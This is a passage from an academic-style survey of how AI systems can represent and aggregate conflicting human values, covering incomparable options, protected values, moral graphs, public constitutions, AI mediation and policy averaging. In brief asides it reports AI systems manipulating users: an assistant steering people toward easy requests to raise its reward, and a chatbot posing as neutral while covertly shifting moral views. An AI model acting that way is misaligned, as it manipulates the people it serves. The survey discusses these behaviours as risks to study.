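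John Broome and others reply that "better than" is vague, like "bald". Some people are borderline bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that one country is better than the other. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability, but he relies on a principle about comparatives to which several philosophers have published counterexamples.

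The dispute affects what counts as a justified choice. For Chang, a choice can be justified only if the options stand in some positive relation, so it can be justified when they are on a par but not when they are incomparable. If the comparison is vague, it may be indeterminate which choice is justified. On any of these views, a single score for each country is more precise than the facts it represents.

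### Representing gaps with a set of utility functions

An analyst can represent incomparable options by using several utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if every function scores it at least as high, and better if at least one function also scores it higher. If one function scores the first option higher and another function scores the second higher, the two options are unranked, so the overall ranking is a *partial order*.

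Suppose staying scores 8 for liberty and 2 for security, moving scores 2 and 8, and moving with the bonus scores 2 and 8.5. The person can say only that liberty's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Weight of liberty | Stay | Move | Move with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Moving with the bonus scores higher than moving without it at every weight, but whether either version of the move scores higher than staying depends on the weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The set also shows that the move's security score would have to rise from 8 to above 11 for moving to score higher than staying at every weight.

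Simplifying the set can lose this information. If the analyst keeps only the middle weight of 0.5, staying and moving tie, so moving with the bonus beats staying. If the analyst keeps only each option's lowest and highest total, moving's total ranges from 4.4 to 5.6, and moving with the bonus from 4.6 to 5.9. These ranges overlap, so they no longer show that the bonus is an improvement.

The axiom of *completeness* requires a person to rank every pair of options or call them equal. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok drop this axiom, keep the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, and prove that a set of utility functions can represent preferences between lotteries.

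### Pooling several communities

The same method can combine communities if the developer puts every community's utility functions into one set. One option is then better than another only when no community ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. This rule, called the *unanimity order*, needs no comparison of units between communities, so tripling one community's scores has no effect.

The unanimity order can't rank much, however. The first of the three communities ranks the faith-based reply above the mixed one and the mixed one above the secular one, which gives three pairwise comparisons. When the second community joins, only the shared preference for the mixed reply over the secular one remains. The third community prefers the secular reply to the mixed one, so adding it leaves none. Each new community can keep or remove a judgement of "at least as good", but can't add one. Removing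 the judgement in one direction can turn a tie into a strict preference. If ten communities were each equally likely to prefer either of two options, they would all agree in only one case in 512.

The unanimity order can still rule out some replies. If all three communities prefer each of these replies to one that tells the user to get over it, the order excludes that one. The unanimity order corresponds to Harsanyi's weighted sum with the weights left unspecified, and it keeps exactly the comparisons that hold whatever the weights are.

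Amartya Sen's rule for such cases is to choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. All three replies meet this condition, so the assistant needs another procedure to decide what to do. It could show the user several replies, ask a question first, draw at random, or use a default. Each of these affects which community's preferences prevail. For example, a default of keeping the present energy policy gives anyone who likes that policy a veto over changing it.

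Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against letting a utility function supply missing preferences without anyone noticing. An assistant built that way might reliably steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference.

### The money-pump objection

Critics argue that incomplete preferences expose people to easily avoidable losses. Suppose someone can move with the bonus. They swap this option for staying, since neither is better, and then swap staying for moving without the bonus, for the same reason. They have given up €100 a year for nothing, and would pay a small fee to get the original offer back. Someone who kept repeating this cycle would be a *money pump*. Johan Gustafsson uses such an argument to defend completeness, and then relies on completeness to defend other axioms of expected utility theory.

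Thornley's reply, which Petersen later formalised, is that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the move with the bonus, the person would refuse the move without it. Under this rule, two people facing the same offers may have to choose differently because of what they turned down before. But Gustafsson's argument assumes that only what lies ahead should matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the reply casts doubt on that assumption, and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness.

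Broome's answer is similar. Someone who chooses to stay rather than move with the bonus also chooses to stay over any worse version of the move. People may change their minds, provided they disown the earlier choice. Others point out that a career, for instance, is worth choosing only if one sticks with it, so people who constantly switch miss the reasons for choosing one.

These replies are convincing when applied to a person who remembers past choices. But an assistant that keeps no record of what a user has turned down couldn't follow Thornley's rule, and one that serves a whole community would need to know whose refusals count.

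### Values that people refuse to trade

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, study values that people resist trading for others, particularly for economic gains. They suggest that such values express absolute rules about actions, which apply whatever the consequences.

A finite weight can't represent a refusal of this kind because it sets an exchange rate between the protected value and ordinary benefit. If the protected value has a weight of 100 and ordinary benefit has a weight of 1, then 101 units of benefit outweigh one unit of the protected value. Raising the weight to a million only increases the amount of benefit needed to outweigh it.

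An infinite weight causes other problems. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if one survey respondent puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another respondent puts an infinite value on something that conflicts with saving the forest, the survey can't support any decision. The median avoids the first problem, since the median of 5, 10, 10, 20 and infinity is 10, but it sets a price on the forest that the objector rejects.

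There are three common alternatives. Suppose a council must choose one of four plans for a 100-hectare forest.

| Plan | Hectares kept | Other benefit | Total with a weight of 100 per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 99 | 150 | 10,050 |
| 3 | 90 | 900 | 9,900 |
| 4 | 40 | 7,000 | 11,000 |

The weighted sum selects plan 4, and each alternative selects a different plan:

- *Lexical priority* compares hectares first and considers other benefits only to break a tie. It selects plan 1.
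- A *threshold* of 90 hectares gives the forest priority until 90 hectares are safe, and uses the ordinary weights after that. It selects plan 2.
- A *hard constraint* of 90 hectares rules out any plan that keeps fewer, then selects the largest other benefit. It selects plan 3.

Under lexical priority, saving one more square metre of forest would justify giving up any other benefit. If surveyors measure the forest finely enough, plans will hardly ever tie, so other benefits will almost never affect the choice. A threshold avoids this, but it makes the step from 90 hectares to 89 worse than any loss of other benefits, while the step from 91 to 90 lowers the total by only 100 units. Someone has to justify setting the threshold at 90. The hard constraint uses the same threshold, and hectares above it add no value. If a fire has already destroyed 20 hectares, no plan can meet the constraint,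 while the other two rules still favour the plan that saves the most forest.

### Why lexical priority has no utility function

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that when both quantities are continuous, no real-valued utility function can represent lexical priority, however large its numbers.

Suppose such a function existed. For any amount x of forest, keeping x hectares with a benefit of 1 is better than keeping x hectares with a benefit of 0, so there is an interval between their utilities. The interval for any larger amount lies entirely above the one for x, because more forest is better whatever the other benefits. The intervals therefore don't overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 100 than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for all the intervals.

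With a limited list of options, a large weight can imitate lexical priority. If the smallest difference between plans is one square metre and no benefit exceeds 7,000, any weight above 70 million per hectare is large enough. This fails once someone proposes a plan with a larger benefit or a smaller difference in area. A reward model has the same limitation. Recording two numbers and comparing them in order avoids this problem.

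### Constraints that conflict

Combining the constraints of several communities means keeping only the options that every community permits. Suppose the religious community forbids any reply to the grieving user that leaves out God, and the secular community forbids any reply that mentions God. Every reply, including silence, breaks one of these rules.

When utility functions are pooled, any finite list of options contains at least one that is not ranked below any other under the unanimity order. But constraints can rule out every option, because they forbid options outright instead of comparing them.

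The developer could choose the reply with the least serious violation, but comparing seriousness requires the exchange rate that both communities rejected. Ranking the constraints means deciding whose refusal matters more. Applying each constraint only to the community that holds it works for private conversations. Like user choice, it doesn't work for shared decisions such as the one about the forest.

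### How firm the refusals are

People react strongly when others weigh sacred values against money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes a *taboo trade-off*, which sets a sacred value against a secular one such as money, from a *tragic trade-off* between two sacred values. In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who had to decide whether to save a boy called Johnny. In the taboo version, the alternative was to spend $1 million on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, it was to save another boy.

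On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage was 5.71 when the director thought for a long time and chose the hospital's other needs over saving Johnny. When he saved Johnny, outrage was 1.51 if he decided quickly but 3.43 if he took a long time. In the tragic case, people were less outraged by slow decisions than by quick ones. A system that put a very large weight on life might always reach the same decision as a hard constraint and still offend people because it had weighed life against other values.

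Communities also differ in what they protect. Among politically active students, conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged by proposals to buy and sell things like votes, body organs and adoption rights, while libertarians barely reacted. Lim and Baron found the same general properties of protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and reported that neither posturing nor strength of feeling seemed to explain them.

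Yet many refusals weaken when people are questioned about them. Baron and Leshner asked people which actions they would reject no matter how great the benefits, then asked them to imagine a benefit that might justify some of those actions. In one experiment, the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for the questions the researchers challenged and hardly changed for the others. When two protected values conflicted, people said in 66% of cases that it wouldn't be immoral to sacrifice at least one of them.

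The risk of harm also mattered for protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held". Some participants said they would accept a genetically engineered wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then. They still approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

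The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that phrase suggests. Participants maintained most of the refusals that were challenged, the samples were small and contained many students, and the choices were hypothetical. Another study, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with strong protected values were unaffected by how the researchers described the outcomes, while people with few protected values were affected. By contrast, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. They may have reconsidered, or the new description may only have hidden what they objected to.

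Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs at low risks and extrapolating. If someone accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of losing a species in return for €1, simple extrapolation gives a price of €10 million for the species. But the person may treat so small a risk as zero, in which case that figure doesn't measure how much they value the species. Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept such extrapolation.

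### Whether preferences are enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI alignment researchers should stop treating preferences as a complete account of human values. Utility functions assume that any two options can be compared, and preferences leave out people's reasons, an objection Edelman and colleagues also raise. A system without those reasons is unlikely to predict how someone would judge an unfamiliar option. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

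One proposal models a human decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each value, such as helpfulness or honesty. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, leaving some options unranked, and finally decides. Lexical priority and constraints can both result from the weighing stage.

They also think gaps could be useful for safety. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for following an easy instruction and 6 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total over all conversations. It would gain by persuading users to ask for easier things. If it could instead rank any two outcomes within a series of instructions, but not outcomes from different series, it would have no consistent reason to steer users from one series to another.

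A defender of utility functions can accept much of this and still treat helpfulness and honesty as inputs to a function that records how a person trades them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that such a function still ranks every pair of options and doesn't explain the trade-offs. But they concede that utility functions are usefully compact, since a full list of comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They also accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within a narrow task, that systems with complete preferences may be safe, and that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale.

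Their own target for alignment is a set of standards suited to an AI system's role, such as that of a good assistant, which all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. The aggregation problem remains, because communities that disagree about the faith-based reply will probably also disagree about what a good assistant should tell a grieving user. If everyone has to agree, they can settle only what the unanimity order already settles, unless the negotiation changes some people's minds. To change minds, the communities would have to exchange reasons, which utility functions and lists of constraints don't contain.

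## Values written as text and graphs

A value written in words can include the reasons for holding it, which utilities and constraints leave out. In examples from Edelman and colleagues, someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after their health to be there for their children.

A single word isn't enough, though, because people use the same word for different things, as they did with fairness. In the short talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) observes that one person's idea of freedom may be entirely different from another's, and describes three ways of being honest. One person checks whether a statement feels right and whether he can fully stand behind it. Another checks whether listeners might take his words to mean something stronger than he intends. A third checks whether his evidence supports the claim.

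### Moral Graph Elicitation

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a more exact way to write values down. It defines a value as a set of criteria that someone uses to make choices and cares about for their own sake. When you choose a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it's open and that it's quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

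A *values card* lists what a person with a given value pays attention to. The card for "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. *Moral Graph Elicitation* collects such cards and arranges them:

1. Participants choose a question that someone might ask ChatGPT and say what it should consider in its answer. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asks about their own past choices, people they admire, or the good that a slogan protects, until it can write a card. Participants can edit the card.
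2. GPT-4 merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who used to act on one card and now acts on another, in a context such as advising a person in distress. Participants say whether that person has become wiser.
4. If most participants say yes and few disagree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*.
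5. PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, gives each card a score within each context.

Here, one value is wiser than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what the second was about or balance it against something else. Participants thought a parent became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between them.

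PageRank counts indirect support as well as direct support. In its usual form, it gives every card the same starting score and adds 85% of the score of each card that points to it, split if that card points to several. Suppose cards P and Q point to A, and A points to D. With a starting score of 1, P and Q each score 1, A scores 2.7 and D scores about 3.3. D ranks first even though it has one incoming arrow and A has two. The researchers want this result, and compare it to finding the best candidate for a job by following a chain of referrals. But the method assumes that if A is wiser than P and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than P, a comparison that people may never have voted on.

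The score also depends on which cards the method merges. The method converts each card into a list of numbers, finds cards with similar lists, and prompts GPT-4 to decide whether they are the same. Suppose P points to X and Q points to Y, and X and Y tie at 1.85. If two participants wrote different versions of P, both pointing to X, and GPT-4 fails to match them, X rises to 2.7 and wins. When the researchers checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt well represented by theirs.

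### What 500 Americans thought of it

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people recruited to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They chose three divisive questions, in which a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

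Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair. The paper describes the fairness result in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. In an appendix, 89% of those with a "less wise" card endorsed the winning card over their own. The appendix version would be much stronger evidence of agreement, because people can accept their card's position as fair and still prefer that card to the winner.

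The researchers also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, in which participants voted on short statements instead. Their method scored higher on every question they report. But they had designed that method, and a conversation about someone's own life may feel more respectful than a list of statements, regardless of how the researchers use the answers. Participants also hadn't used an assistant trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the trial, wrote in an earlier account, *OpenAI x DFT*, that it expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences.

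One published interview shows how the process can fail to record a disagreement. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions about her own life, the interviewer offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT helps users follow their own religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The interviewer replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's interactions with her, although the study's purpose was to build one graph for everybody. She repeated her condition and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value, but the card in the transcript doesn't include the condition.

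The paper treats this as a success because the process turned a slogan into something other people could share. That is partly true, since the card captures the importance of faith in her decisions. But she also believed that other religions are false, and said so twice. Someone who looked only at the cards would overestimate how much she agreed with other participants.

The researchers also tested whether cards written for one question would suit another. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers conclude that cards carry over to new situations. However, they chose which cards to show partly by similarity to the participant's own card, so cards from other questions were already likely to appeal.

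### Whether people agree about what is wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation relies on people agreeing about which value is wiser even when they hold different ones. Participants in the American sample mostly agreed. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and only two failed because people disagreed about the direction. In some cases a Republican and a Democrat voted for different cards but both judged a third card wiser than their own. The graph contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows.

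GPT-4 may have produced some of this agreement, because it was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A stronger test would show people every pair of values in both directions, for instance by adding a story about a parent who learns that curiosity fades without discipline. If people approved of both stories, they would be responding to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say measuring it will take more work.

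Other experiments suggest that a language model interviewer can change the values it is supposed to record, even in a short conversation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice from ChatGPT influenced whether people would sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach while steering people's ratings of immoral acts in a chosen direction. Nobody told the interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation to persuade anyone, so these results don't show that it changed participants' values.

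Agreement across a whole sample can also hide a community that disagrees. If 90% of participants belong to one community and all accept an arrow, and the other 10% belong to another and all reject it, the arrow has 90% support. The institute drops an arrow if a substantial minority prefers the opposite direction, so the result depends on what size of minority counts as substantial. The institute gives no extra weight to arrows that both communities accept.

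The trial covered only Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it is still unknown how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. The closest international evidence is about wise people rather than wise values. For *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024), Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues asked people to compare figures such as a scientist, a teacher and a 75-year-old on 19 characteristics. Two broad qualities accounted for most of the answers: reflectiveness, which includes logical thinking and emotional control, and socio-emotional awareness, which includes care for others' feelings.

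People in different regions placed the figures in almost the same positions on reflectiveness (average correlation 0.97), but agreed less on socio-emotional awareness (0.81). Among equally reflective figures, people in five of the eight regions rated the more socially and emotionally aware ones as less wise, while there was no clear effect in North America, South America or Morocco. These results give some reason to expect agreement across cultures, but less on cards about empathy or comforting someone, which are the ones that matter for the grieving user. This conclusion is tentative because the samples weren't representative of their countries.

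If two communities draw arrows in opposite directions between the same two values, the method leaves both out. Neither value then ranks above the other, as in a partial order, and the assistant has to use its discretion. For conflicts that are really about power, the researchers suggest separate models or a vote.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world, followed by a model trained on it. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant for a smaller step, generating training data and fine-tuning an open model. By June 2025 the institute was also working on economic institutions for a world with advanced AI. Later that year, Edelman and colleagues wrote that structured models of value in general were still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

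### Public constitutions and group-aware consensus

A *constitution* in this field is a written list of principles for an AI system. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model compares pairs of responses according to these principles, and its choices replace many of the human comparisons used in training. The developer normally writes the list, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic tried in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, members of the public submit statements and vote on each other's.

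The votes took place on Polis, which sorts people into opinion groups based on their votes. It can score each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which is the groups' agreement rates multiplied together. Suppose two groups are the same size. Statement A has the agreement of 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, and statement B has the agreement of 60% of each.

| How the software groups people | Score for A | Score for B | Higher score |
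|---|---|---|---|
| One merged group | 62.5% | 60% | A |
| Two equal groups | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | B |
| First group split in two | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.271 | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216 | A |
| Second group split in two | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.086 | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216 | B |

Multiplication favours B because a low rate in one group pulls down the whole product. The formula is the Nash product again, with each group's agreement rate as its gain. It also counts every group equally, regardless of size, so how participants are divided into groups matters here, as it did for majorities. In the last two rows, nobody has changed their vote, and both halves of the split group have the same agreement rates as before. Participants write the statements, but a statistical procedure sets the number of groups, and that number can determine which statements enter the constitution.

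Vague wording can also raise a value's score by hiding disagreement between groups. Suppose "the assistant should respect religion" gets 90% agreement in both a religious and a secular group, for a score of 0.81. The religious group takes it to mean that the assistant should support a user's faith, while the secular group takes it to mean that the assistant should keep out of religious matters. If each reading, stated explicitly, gets 90% agreement in one group and 40% in the other, each scores only 0.36.

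Klingefjord and colleagues find this pattern in the statements that Collective Constitutional AI produced, which include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". It's hard to see how an assistant could apply either to a user who says, "I'm struggling with a loss." The researchers were promoting a rival method, but readers can check the examples themselves. Voting on statements does have an advantage over interviews, because people vote directly on words that another participant wrote, without a language model as an intermediary at that stage.

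Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences over principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. The votes show how many people support each statement, but not which statement should take priority in a particular conversation.

### The Habermas Machine

Instead of choosing among statements that participants wrote, a system can draft new ones for them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss such a system, the *Habermas Machine*, which several of them built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in small groups, as follows:

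1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, and converts the predictions into one ranking per participant.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that participants will see.
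5. Participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and participants vote again.

The voting rule, called the *Schulze method*, can choose a winner even when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, faith beat mixed with 70%, mixed beat secular with 75%, and secular beat faith with 55%. The method compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is its smallest majority. Faith reaches secular through mixed with a strength of 70, while secular reaches faith with a strength of 55, so faith ranks above secular. Faith also ranks above mixed, by 70 to 55, and wins.

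An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings, using rules that ranged from a plain sum to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. Tessler and colleagues argue that combining scores relies on a questionable comparison of how strongly different people feel, and gives participants a reason to exaggerate. The current system therefore still predicts scores but uses only their order.

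The experiments involved groups of up to five people in the United Kingdom. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the main results held up in a representative sample of the UK population.

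When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, they found that the predicted rankings and the vote contributed most to the quality of the statements. Much of the success therefore came from selecting among drafts, which depends on accurate predictions. If three of five people would prefer one draft to another and the model gets one of those three wrong, the other draft wins three to two, and the group may never see the draft that most of them would prefer. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

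The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised statements gave minority views more than a proportional share of the weight. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities. But the Schulze method treats every ranking equally, so the extra weight presumably came from the drafts or the predictions, where nobody had chosen it as a rule.

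*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* surveys several critics who object to the system's aim. Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system's training data, target and voting rule all reflect particular views of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also criticise the wider hope that technology can solve political problems, which they think weakens politics and the organisations that connect citizens to it. A result like "56% preferred the statement" doesn't answer these objections, because people can prefer a statement even if the discussion behind it was poor.

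In larger groups, a statement that pleases a thousand people may say very little. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally the ten clusters. People could then inspect the statements at each level. But if a bare majority decided at every level, a statement could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents.

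*Habermolt* (2026) describes another approach, by Fish and colleagues, which replaces the single statement with a slate of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A slate preserves the disagreement, but a developer who wants one assistant for everybody would still have to turn the slate into a single decision.

### The model that interprets the text

A written principle has no effect until someone or something applies it, usually a language model in an AI system. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant with the principle "be helpful to users" and a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could reasonably read "helpful" as giving the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. In the earlier models, the matrices of interpretations gave how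 far each action promotes each value. Here the language model makes that judgement, and there is no record of it to look up.

Edelman and colleagues also argue that ambiguity makes errors hard to correct. If the assistant does something harmful, the developer may not know whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or weighed the two badly. Adding "but be safe" might prevent the harm, or it might make the assistant refuse every medical question.

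This argument rests on examples, so it leaves open how often two interpreters of the same principle would disagree. The paraphrase tests described earlier don't answer this, because they compared one model's responses to different wordings rather than different models' interpretations of the same wording. The Habermas Machine provides some evidence about different models. A small, older model trained on participants' rankings predicted their preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model did. Both models received the same opinions, so replacing the model could change which statement wins even if the participants' wording stays the same.

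Values cards leave less room for interpretation than a word like "honesty", but someone still has to decide whether a reply responds to "signs of genuine curiosity". Klingefjord and colleagues propose two ways to train an assistant on the moral graph. In the first, people or a language model rate how well each reply follows the highest-scoring card for the context. In the second, the developer generates a reply for each card and fits a reward model that prefers replies based on wiser cards. Both methods turn the cards back into scores or comparisons. The developer can trace a score back to a card and the people who wrote it, which ordinary comparison data don't allow. But the trained reward contains no more of their reasons than any other reward does.

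A language model can supply the values themselves. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) prompts a model to answer as a typical member of a given culture. The model must choose the two to four most important principles for a question, rank them in plain language, explain the main trade-off and give an answer consistent with the ranking. This makes its priorities much easier to check than an answer alone would. However, members of that culture don't write the principles or the ranking, so someone would have to ask them whether the result describes their values or only the model's impression of them.

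## What lies halfway between two value systems

When two communities have to share one assistant, the developer can seek a compromise halfway between them by averaging the communities' scores, their choices or the behaviour of each community's own assistant. Each method gives a different midpoint.

Suppose a religious community scores the faith-based reply (A), the mixed reply (B) and the secular reply (C) at 4, 3 and 0, and a secular community scores them at 0, 3 and 4, in comparable units. The developer trains with the RLHF objective given earlier. *EXACT* (2026) derives the policy that maximises it:

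π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and many papers call 1/β the *temperature*. If β is 1 and the starting policy π_base gives all three replies the same probability, an assistant trained only for the religious community gives A 72% of the time, B 27% and C 1%. An assistant trained only for the secular community gives A 1% of the time, B 27% and C 72%.

| What the developer averages | A | B | C | Expected score for each community |
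|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.58 |
| Choices between pairs of replies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 2.44 |
| Policies | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 2.27 |

The average rewards are 2, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 7.4, 20.1 and 7.4, so B gets 20.1/34.9, or 58%. Averaging the policies amounts to tossing a coin to decide which community's assistant answers. Each assistant gives B only 27% of the time because its community likes another reply slightly better, so the mixture also gives B 27% of the time.

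The middle row gives the result when a developer pools comparisons from equal numbers of people in each community. The religious community picks A over B 73% of the time and the secular community 5%, for an average of 39%. The reward that fits these pooled choices puts B ahead of A by only 0.45, whereas the average of the two communities' rewards puts it ahead by 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also averages choice probabilities, but between a starting policy and people's preferences rather than between two communities.

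### Multiplying policies and mixing them

Averaging the rewards gives the same result as taking a *geometric mean* of the two policies, which multiplies probabilities where an ordinary average adds them. Let t be how far the developer wants to go from the first community to the second. Raising the first policy to the power 1 − t and the second to the power t, then multiplying, gives

π₁^(1−t) × π₂^t ∝ π_base^((1−t)+t) × exp(β[(1−t) r₁ + t r₂])

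The exponents on π_base add to one, so the right-hand side, once rescaled to sum to one, is the policy for the weighted average of the rewards. In the example, the geometric mean for A is √(0.721 × 0.013), or 0.098, and for B it is 0.265. Dividing by the total for all three replies, 0.461, gives 0.21 and 0.58, as in the table. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) gives a version of this result, which lets a developer try different compromises without retraining. Both policies must have the same starting policy and β.

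An ordinary average, or *arithmetic mixture*, adds the two exponentials, which doesn't give the exponential of an average. A reply does well under the geometric mean only if both policies support it, whereas support from one is enough under the arithmetic mixture. If one community's assistant would never give a particular reply, that reply has zero probability under the geometric mean.

Either the geometric mean or the arithmetic mixture can be the policy closest to both communities' policies, depending on the direction in which one measures KL divergence. The geometric mean minimises the average divergence from the compromise to the two policies, a fact that Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) use in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. Divergence in this direction heavily penalises a compromise for giving replies that one community's assistant would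 hardly ever give. The arithmetic mixture minimises the average divergence in the other direction, which penalises leaving out replies that one of the assistants often gives.

Language models add a complication because they write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the two models' probabilities for each next token isn't the same as multiplying their probabilities for whole replies. In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, two policies both start with token 0 with probability 3/8 and token 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both choose evenly between two endings. After 1, each gives 90% to a different ending. For whole replies, this disagreement multiplies the weight of the token 1 branch in the geometric mean by 0.6. Since 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8, the two branches have equal weight, and each should get half the probability. The token-by-token method picks the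 first token without accounting for the later disagreement, so it starts with 1 five eighths of the time and enters the branch where the policies conflict too often.

Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that generates several complete replies and chooses among them using the disagreement recorded while generating them. On problems small enough to calculate exactly, the first step of this correction removed about 70–95% of the average error. The number of replies it needs can grow exponentially with their length.

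A developer who wants each community's assistant to answer half the time should toss a coin once per reply. Arithmetic mixing can also go wrong here, because averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights amounts to tossing the coin again for every token. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this problem by averaging how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. For a language model, if one assistant had a 30% chance of writing the reply so far and the other had 10%, the first assistant's next-token probabilities get three quarters of the weight.

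### When the middle reply is too weak

Now suppose both communities value the mixed reply, B, at only 1.5. If w is the weight on the religious community, replies A, B and C have weighted totals of 4w, 1.5 and 4(1 − w). For any w, A or C totals at least 2, so no weight makes B the best single reply. But maximin over single replies selects B, because A and C each leave one community with 0.

We can plot each reply as a point, with the religious community's score on one axis and the secular community's on the other, which gives (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4). All three belong to the *Pareto front* for single replies, the set of outcomes where one community can't do better without the other doing worse. B, at (1.5, 1.5), lies below the straight line between the other two, so the front bends inward there and is *non-convex*.

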